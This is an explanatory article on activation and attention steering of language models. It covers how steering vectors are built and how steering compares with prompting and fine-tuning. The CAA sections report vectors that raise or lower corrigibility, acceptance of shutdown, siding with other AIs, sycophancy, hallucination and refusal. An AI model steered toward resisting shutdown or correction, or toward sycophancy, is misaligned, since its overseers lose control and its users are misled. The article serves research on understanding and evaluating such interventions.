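# Activation and attention steering of language models, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

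## Four ways to change what a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. People usually change a finished model's behaviour by prompting, which means writing new instructions into its input, or by fine-tuning, which means training it further so that its weights change. Steering techniques leave the weights unchanged and edit the numbers that the model computes between input and output while it runs. Activation steering adds to or rescales the model's internal states, and attention steering changes how much influence chosen parts of the prompt have.

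Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, trace the idea to interpretability research, where researchers used such edits to study what a network's parts do. They also note that steering methods have mostly been compared with one another or with prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning, which makes it harder to tell when steering is worth the effort.

### One token's path through the model

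Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The account below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks each token up in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a vector: a list of $d$ numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

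$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$. (The attention block also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which the shorthand leaves out.) Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

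After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The program uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model uses only the final token's vector for this choice because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the final one has access to the whole text.

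Activation steering is possible because each layer of the model adds its output to the residual stream. A vector added to the stream at layer 15 stays in the sum through to the output, and every later layer computes with it.

### The attention formula

Attention is the only step in which information moves between tokens. Each layer does it several times in parallel, in units called attention heads (the original transformer had eight per layer). Every head has its own learned matrices, which turn a token's activation into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$ up to and including $i$:

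$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query and key point in the same direction. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key, keeps scores from growing as $d_k$ increases, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would hamper training. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the output is the average of the values $v_j$ weighted by $a_{ij}$. Another matrix converts this output back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

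The attention weights for a given token lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so giving more weight to one part of the prompt means giving less to the rest.

### Asking for a formal answer, four times over

Suppose a user types "Why is the sky blue?" and a developer wants the answer in formal English.

With prompting, the developer puts an instruction such as "Answer formally" in front of the question. This adds tokens with their own keys and values, but leaves the weights and the way the model computes unchanged. If the model learned in training to follow instructions, its attention heads pick up information from those tokens as it generates the answer, and formal wording becomes more probable.

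With fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with formal answers and trains the model on them. Training changes the weights, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the model then tends to answer formally even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and memory. It freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to learn instead of almost 17 million.

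Activation steering needs no instruction in the prompt at all. The developer finds a direction $v$ in activation space that goes with formality, for instance by subtracting the average activation on casual answers from the average on formal ones, and adds it to the residual stream while the model generates:

$$x^{l} \;\rightarrow\; x^{l} + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ should make the answer more casual. Ostermann and colleagues cite 2024 work by Konen and colleagues that used this method to steer formality, emotional tone and authorial voice.

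Attention steering, by contrast, keeps "Answer formally" in the prompt and increases the attention it receives. The developer marks the positions of those tokens, called the instruction span, and changes their attention scores before the softmax. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) shows that several methods amount to adding a constant to some of the scores, which multiplies the matching $e^{s_{ij}}$ terms by a fixed factor. If the span receives 10% of a head's attention and the factor is 3, its share becomes $0.3/(0.3+0.9)$, or 25%, and the share of everything else drops from 90% to 75%. The method can only amplify an instruction already in the prompt. If the model can't interpret "Answer formally", more attention to the phrase may not help.

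All four methods change the model's activations and output probabilities, but they differ in where the developer makes the change. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an IBM software toolkit, classifies methods this way. It groups activation and attention steering as "state" control because both act only while the model runs and don't change it permanently. It also has a separate category for methods that act after the model has computed its probabilities, such as forbidding certain words.

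### Data, computing power and access

Prompting needs no data or training, though results can depend heavily on the phrasing. Full fine-tuning needs a training set and substantial hardware, and the model may lose abilities it had before. LoRA needs less hardware but still requires a training run.

Activation steering usually needs more preparation than prompting and less than fine-tuning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 72 contrastive pairs per concept. Each pair is two responses to the same instruction, only one of which expresses the concept. The simplest methods average activations over such examples. Others learn the vector by gradient descent, as fine-tuning does, and the paper found that these methods tend to give better results relative to the side effects they cause. Activation steering therefore leaves the model's weights unchanged,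 but the steering vector itself sometimes has to be trained. Attention steering needs no examples to build a vector, but users still have to choose a strength, and some versions require a search for the right attention heads.

Access is the harder constraint. Anyone can prompt a model through a chat window, and a company can fine-tune a closed model if the provider runs the training. Both kinds of steering require reading and changing the model's internals at every step. Guardieiro and colleagues give this as a reason for experimenting on Llama 3 8B, whose weights anyone can download. Even with an open model, software can limit access. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models efficiently, restricts access to internal states, and *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents a plug-in that works around this. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework built on vLLM, has a reported speed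 5.5 to 11.4 times that of earlier frameworks.

As of December 2026, no major provider appears to offer customers steering of its models. Anthropic once tested a "Beta Steering API" that let interested developers adjust a subset of Claude's internal features, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*. The interpretability company Goodfire ran a hosted service called Ember for Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Llama model. A notice on Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, which originally promoted the technique, now lists the demo and the API as deprecated since February 2026. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* offers the company's current product, Silico, on request to firms that train or fine-tune their own models. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, according to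 The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Anyone else who wants to steer a model has to run an open one themselves.

### How researchers score the result

A steered model that produces repetitive nonsense such as "Pursuant to the pursuant matter pursuant to" might still pass a test for formality alone. Researchers therefore score several qualities of the output at once, usually with another language model as judge.

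Yang and colleagues have a judge give each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept, for fluency, and for relevance, meaning whether it addresses what the user asked. They then take the harmonic mean of the three, a convention from an earlier benchmark called AxBench:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

where $C$ is the concept score, $I$ relevance and $F$ fluency, and $O$ is 0 if any of them is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An elegant formal reply that ignores the sky altogether gets 2, 0 and 2, and so scores nothing.

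Other papers use other scales. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has a judge rate the wanted trait and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100. Coherence there means fluency, structure and grammar. What one paper calls fluency is roughly what another calls coherence.

Steering should also not harm abilities unrelated to its target. For example, making a model formal should not make it worse at algebra. To check for such off-target effects, Yang and colleagues run the steered and unsteered models on the same standard tests and compute the difference in scores. The tests include MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), MATH (mathematics problems) and JailbreakBench (attempts to get harmful answers).

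Steering strength matters a great deal because a stronger push usually produces more of the target behaviour but makes everything else worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* uses the strength that most increases the trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of the unsteered model's. Guardieiro and colleagues require only an average fluency of 1 out of 2, which is fairly lenient. Yang and colleagues plot the whole curve over many strengths. This is probably the fairest method, since two papers can otherwise report quite different results for the same vector because they chose different strengths.

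### IFEval

Judges make mistakes, but a short program can check some instructions without one. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark IFEval from such instructions in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. The instructions come in 25 types, including word limits, required or forbidden words, a number of bullet points, JSON output and a ban on commas. Each of the 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. For example, one prompt asks for an email template inviting people to a meeting, with at least 500 words, the keywords "correlated" and "experiencing", and no commas.

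IFEval reports accuracy per instruction and per prompt, where a prompt counts only if the response satisfies every instruction in it. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 scored 83.6% per instruction and 76.9% per prompt in late 2023. Loose scoring also accepts a response if it passes after the program removes formatting asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This avoids failing an otherwise correct response because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a response that exceeds its word limit, since removing a line may bring it under.

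*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists several successors to IFEval with more varied or complicated constraints, such as FollowBench, ComplexBench and IFBench. IFEval remains common in steering research. Some experiments use it to test whether steering makes a model follow format instructions better, while Yang and colleagues use it to detect damage. It doesn't help with the running example, because no simple program can decide whether an answer is formal.

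### The case for steering

Advocates of steering say that its strength is adjustable, it needs no retraining, it takes up no room in the prompt, and it works through a component that people can inspect.

Adjustable strength is the most distinctive of these. A developer can write "be very formal" in a prompt, but a prompt has no numerical setting that can be raised in small steps. In Goodfire's example of conciseness, average response length varied with the strength of the intervention. The useful range is limited, though. When Miehling and colleagues raised the strength of attention steering on a small Qwen model, IFEval accuracy, which they were trying to improve, was best at a setting of about 10 to 15. Beyond that, accuracy fell, and response quality, which was already declining, fell further. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that every activation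 steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also did more damage overall. Adjusting the strength did make very strong effects possible, but with that added damage.

Of the two kinds of steering, only activation steering saves prompt tokens, since attention steering keeps the instruction in the prompt. The saving is small. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, compared how much memory each method adds to the KV cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5% of the cache, compared with about 0.02% for a steering vector and 0.39% for a rank-8 LoRA correction at one layer. The prompt's share shrinks as contexts get longer, and Wu concludes that efficiency is a weak argument against prompting in practice.

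Because steering requires no retraining, a developer can switch it on for one reply and off for the next, which is hard to do with a fully fine-tuned model. But skipping retraining also limits what steering can achieve. Goodfire itself advised fine-tuning when a model needs new knowledge, because steering only draws on what the model already contains.

The claim about inspection depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If they do, a formality vector represents formality, and one can trace a change in behaviour to a particular direction at a particular layer. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task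 but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. These results show that a vector's effect at one strength does not guarantee its effect at another, which is a problem for the idea that strength works like a dial and for the idea that a vector is a readable component. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results do not show that an ordinary difference of averages does the same.

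## Steering Llama 2 with a vector built from paired answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They tested it on the chat versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released that year. CAA draws on two slightly earlier methods, Activation Addition and Inference-Time Intervention, and it made the ordinary difference of averages the standard way to build a steering vector.

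### Activation Addition

Activation Addition, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream at one layer. It subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplies the result by a steering strength, and adds it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model steered with the Love vector wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

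In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, a vector built from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of completions containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. Steering had a smaller effect on toxicity. In OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but also made the text less fluent. Prompting OPT to be less toxic raised the score to 0.200. This is weak evidence about prompting in general, because OPT is a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

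A vector built from a single pair of prompts also includes every difference between them besides the intended one. Panickssery and colleagues report that this method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so CAA averages over hundreds of pairs.

### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2, more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear classifier, called a probe, could tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations. The probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers, which suggested that the model contained information it was not using.

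They trained one probe for each attention head. Many did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model generated each token, shifted those heads' outputs towards the average for true answers and away from the average for false ones. The shift is the same every time, so a developer can also add it permanently to the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output.

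The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment". On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the intervention doubled this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On plain LLaMA 7B, the intervention did less well than prompting when each method could use only 5% of the questions. The model scored 30.5% unmodified, 36.1% with fine-tuning, 43.5% with the intervention, and 49.5% with a prompt containing example answers. Combining the prompt with the intervention gave 51.4%.

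Li and colleagues also compared steering directions, and found that shifting activations along the difference in means gave 42.3%, while the direction the probe had learned gave 34.8%, not much better than a random direction at 31.2%. So the direction that best separates true from false answers is not necessarily the best for steering. CAA also uses the difference in means, but applies it to the residual stream, so it doesn't need to search for attention heads.

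### The CAA recipe

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the wanted behaviour. For example, one question is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, as its developers would like. Option A is yes and option B is no. A is the positive answer for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change. The contrastive pair is the same question twice, ending once in "(A" and once in "(B". Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a dataset written by people at Anthropic, and used GPT-4 to write those on hallucination and refusal. They had between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour.

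The program runs the model on both prompts and records the activation at the answer letter. The prompts are identical up to that point, so any difference between the two activations must come from the letter and from what it means in that question. Part of the difference comes from the letters themselves, regardless of what they mean. If A is the positive answer in about half the questions, this part mostly cancels in the average.

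When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after a given answer letter, it usually went on to justify that answer, even when it would not normally have expressed that view. The activation at the letter therefore seems to include some preparation for the text that follows, which may explain how a single letter's activation can contain information about corrigibility.

The steering vector for layer $l$ is the average difference over all $N$ pairs:

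$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x^{l}_{i,+} - x^{l}_{i,-}\right)$$

Here $x^{l}_{i,+}$ and $x^{l}_{i,-}$ are the activations at the positive and negative letters of pair $i$.

To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths 1 and −1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 of 32 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the activations separated only by answer letter. About a third of the way through the model, they also began to separate by behaviour, which for refusal happened quite suddenly at layer 10.

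During generation, the program adds $\alpha v$ to that layer's residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. Building a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

An example with three numbers per activation, instead of the 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, shows the arithmetic. Suppose two pairs give these activations:

| | Positive answer | Negative answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
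| Pair 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, −2, 1) |
| Average | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The steering vector is (2, −1, 0). Its last entry is zero because the third number fell by 1 in one pair and rose by 1 in the other, so it had no consistent relation to the behaviour. At strength 2, the program adds (4, −2, 0), and an activation of (1, 1, 1) becomes (5, −1, 1).

An activation that was already at (5, −1, 1) would move just as far, to (9, −3, 1). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises CAA for adding the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. The same strength can therefore give different results in different contexts.

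### Results on seven behaviours

Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector on multiple-choice questions and on open questions without answer options. The multiple-choice score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. For free text, GPT-4 rated each response from 0 to 10. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13:

| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Text, −1 | Text, 0 | Text, +1 |
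|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
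| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

(The paper calls the fifth behaviour "survival instinct", although a high score means that the model accepts being switched off.)

On multiple-choice questions, subtracting the vector lowered all seven scores, but adding it raised only five. The sycophancy vector made the sycophantic answer less likely whether it was added or subtracted, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that CAA steers all the tested behaviours consistently. In free-text answers, adding the vector raised six scores, some by a lot and others by less than a point out of ten, and left the refusal score unchanged.

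The vectors carried over from lettered answers to prose, but success on one test was a poor predictor of success on the other. Steering for sycophancy failed in multiple choice but raised sycophancy slightly in free text, and steering for refusal did the reverse. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran the published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on Llama 2 and had three language models judge 918 free-text responses. They also found that multiple-choice scores and free-text results did not always lead to the same conclusion.

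One possible reason is that a vector built from lettered answers partly encodes the letters. Gao and colleagues tested this on four newer models with questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in some setting. They built vectors with taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C, then changed which letter stood for which label. In one reshuffle, the vector still pushed the model towards the old letter by 3.07 on a log-probability scale, and away from the intended meaning by 0.97. In a test that kept the original letters, the vector would have appeared to work.

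The finding may not apply fully to the Llama 2 vectors. The effect appeared mainly in late layers, and layer 13 of 32 is earlier than any that Gao and colleagues compared in that analysis. On another dataset, of moral judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. But letters seem to have caused some problems in Llama 2 as well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 re-test of CAA by Tan and colleagues, who found that the vectors moved many individual inputs in the wrong direction, which an average can hide completely. They attributed this partly to models favouring certain answer tokens, such as A.

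Panickssery and colleagues also compared the vectors with system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the conversation. A typical one told the model to be corrigible and always willing to accept correction. These are multiple-choice scores for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
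| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector beat the prompt on four behaviours and lost on three, and combining them worked best on five. This is decent evidence that their effects can add up. The evidence that steering beats prompting is weaker, because the prompts were only about a sentence long and, as the paper acknowledges, better ones might have had more effect. The steering strengths in these tests were also modest, because larger ones made the free text worse.

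### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a fixed vector can make a model more corrigible instead of just scrambling its output. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that people use the term for three separate claims. The first is that pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, all differ along the same direction. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third, which steering depends on, is that adding a vector can change one concept and leave others alone.

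For the last layer, the third claim follows from the way a model chooses its next token. Let $x$ be the final activation and $u_y$ the vector for token $y$ in the unembedding matrix. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{x \cdot u_y}$, so the odds of "queen" against "king" are:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = x\cdot(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ adds $\alpha\, v\cdot(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$ to the right-hand side. If that dot product is positive, "queen" becomes steadily more likely relative to "king" as $\alpha$ increases. If $v\cdot(u_{\text{roi}} - u_{\text{king}})$ is zero, where "roi" is French for "king", the same addition doesn't change the odds of "roi" against "king". Park and colleagues proved a general version of this for concepts that can vary independently, as gender and language can. They also found directions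 of this kind for various concepts in Llama 2 7B.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about the training data, such directions arise when a model learns to match the log-odds in that data.

This theory describes the last layer, but CAA adds its vector at layer 13 of 32, and the 19 layers in between do not simply pass the vector along. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proofs cover the final layer, while experiments keep finding that probes and steering work best in the middle of the model. Nobody has fully explained this difference. Panickssery and colleagues offer a possible partial explanation. The effect of their layer-13 vectors dropped steeply when they added them from about layer 17 onwards, perhaps because the model had already used the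 relevant information by then.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a straight direction, is probably false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which some arrange in a spiral. Steering in a straight line from Monday towards Tuesday would eventually leave the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes steering along the curve instead and reports that this moves the output smoothly from one value to the next.

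The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions, is enough for steering. Ostermann and colleagues note that their case for steering does not need the hypothesis to hold for every concept, layer or model. But the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the features that are not linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and dataset each time they make the claim, and to separate whether a probe can read a feature from whether the model uses it. In Inference-Time Intervention, for example, steering along the probe's own direction had only a weak effect, even though the probe could read the feature.

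### Where to read the activations

Among the early methods, Activation Addition takes activations from a short prompt, Inference-Time Intervention from the last token of a complete answer, and CAA from the answer letter. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They added the vector the same way each time and changed only the text and token positions from which they took the activations.

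They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 target behaviours, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, using many emoji, refusing, or giving nonsensical answers. A response counted as a success only if a judge model found that it showed the behaviour and was still readable. The average success rates were:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
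| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from text in which the behaviour had not yet appeared. For emoji, the text was an instruction to use many of them, followed by an ordinary question, with the activation taken just before the reply. Answers full of emoji gave some of the worst vectors. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good source is an activation taken when the model is about to produce the behaviour.

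They then designed prompts that stop at exactly that moment. For example, to make a model talk about dogs, they gave it an instruction and some examples about dogs, followed by an unfinished reply ending in "I feel less stressed with my". Reading the last token of such prompts gave the best results on all three models.

Averages over whole answers still worked in some cases, plausibly because a model halfway through an angry reply is also about to write more of it, so its activations reflect both what it has written and what comes next. Ye and colleagues separated the two with 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends as soon as the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of "big". Activations from before the answer steered far better than activations from text that included it. When they removed the "about to act" direction from vectors made from instructions, questions and answers together,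 success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma 2 and by 0.08 and 0.19 on the other two models.

The activation before a reply also contains information unrelated to the target, such as the topic of the question. Ye and colleagues remove this by running the model on the same final question and unfinished reply, without the instruction and examples, and subtracting the resulting activation. Steering with the difference in means over such pairs raised success on Gemma 2 to 0.863. Subtracting activations from prompts for neutral or opposite behaviour gave 0.601, and subtracting nothing gave 0.288.

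These rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best combination of layers and strength for each vector. But the ranking held when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. Vectors from the instruction and question still beat the answer-only average by 0.20 to 0.29.

CAA may be closer to the "about to act" case than to the weak 0.248 condition. Like that condition, it reads the last token of a prompt that already includes an answer, but the answer is only a letter, which commits the model to a position before it has written any argument for it. This is a guess, because none of the sources in the comparison was a lettered answer.

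The experiment also compares vectors only with one another. The best vectors came from prompts that begin with a plain instruction to show the behaviour, and a developer could have left that instruction in the prompt instead of using a vector.

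## What activation steering costs in coherence and capability

Panickssery and colleagues kept their steering strengths modest because stronger steering made Llama 2's free text worse. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how much CAA can change a model's behaviour when the acceptable loss on standard tests is limited to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

### CAA under a limit on lost accuracy

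Raj applied CAA to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5), using the same seven behaviours as the original CAA study. For each model and behaviour, Raj first found the layer where the vector shifted multiple-choice answers most. This was from layer 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama models and Mistral, but from 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, so the best layer in one model doesn't reliably indicate the best layer in another.

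Raj then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured accuracy on three protected tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Resampling the questions many times gave a lower confidence bound $L_k(\alpha)$ on the change in accuracy on test $k$ at strength $\alpha$. A strength was acceptable under a limit $\varepsilon$ if

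$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

which means that one bad test was enough to rule it out. Raj picked the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, fixed it, and tested it again on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less) make 56 cases:

| Accuracy the model may lose | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that held up on new questions |
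|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Under the 1-point limit, the behaviour carried over to new questions in 23 of the 24 cases, but accuracy stayed within the limit in only 9. This is partly due to statistical uncertainty. If steering changed 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, the true change in accuracy would be zero, but its lower bound would still be about one point below zero. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit may therefore reject some harmless settings.

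Steering moderately raised the probability of the wanted answer, by an average of 12.4 percentage points across the 109 settings that Raj selected. The average was about 17 points in Llama 2 and 16 in Mistral, but only 9 in Llama 3.1 and 8 in Qwen2.5.

Raj also tested whether other vectors would work as well as CAA's, using 20 random vectors of the same length for each setting and 20 vectors made from the same contrastive pairs with the positive and negative labels randomly swapped. On average, neither kind changed the behaviour, and neither did random vectors that disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as CAA did. The effect of a CAA vector therefore depends on its direction, not just its length.

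The vectors with shuffled labels were the hardest to beat. CAA outperformed nearly all 20 of them in 72% of settings, compared with 96% for the random vectors of equal length. A shuffled vector is still a sum of differences between real answers, so by chance it can point partly in the behaviour's direction.

### Damage that the protected tests missed

Raj ran the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two tests not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, over three times the loss the limit allowed on the protected tests. That average is imprecise because each setting ran on only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 cases individually showed a clear fall. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token, rose by 6.63%.

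One plausible reason is that the protected tests compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, while GSM8K requires the model to write out its working. CAA adds the vector at every token of that working, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong.

Written answers also showed weaker control over the behaviours themselves. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model rated the responses from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour they showed. These are averages over the four models:

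| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering could both increase and decrease as intended. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them, which matches the original result on Llama 2. Both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination, even though the vector had worked on multiple-choice questions.

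In 12 cases, all with Llama 3.1, the steered model was still writing after 4,096 tokens. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj subtracted the refusal vector and on 5 of 24 when Raj added the hallucination vector. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this failure because the model writes only an answer. Raj removed those prompts before judging, so the averages in the table make steered Llama 3.1 look somewhat better than it was.

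### A plain vector against a plain prompt

Raj compared steered models with unsteered ones, but a developer also needs to know whether a prompt would have done less damage. Yang and colleagues' evaluation of 23 methods on Gemma 2 includes a vector built by difference in means, as in CAA. The table shows how it and a prompt written by a language model changed the judge's scores, each out of 2, on English instructions:

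| Model and method | Target concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompt | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B, vector | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompt | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, vector | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |

The vector produced less than half as much of the concept as the prompt did, and it reduced relevance and fluency more. The comparison on the smaller model is a little unfair to the vector, because Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the 2B model and later than any layer that Raj found best. In the 9B model, layer 20 is about halfway through, a reasonable place to steer, and the vector still did much worse than the prompt.

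Their overall damage score is the average of eleven measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Because the average depends on how much each measure counts, they recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws no other method beat the prompt on both concept and damage. When a few measures dominated the average, the figure was 89% for the small model and 92% for the large one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a vector that beats the prompt, but for most other priorities the prompt remains unbeaten.

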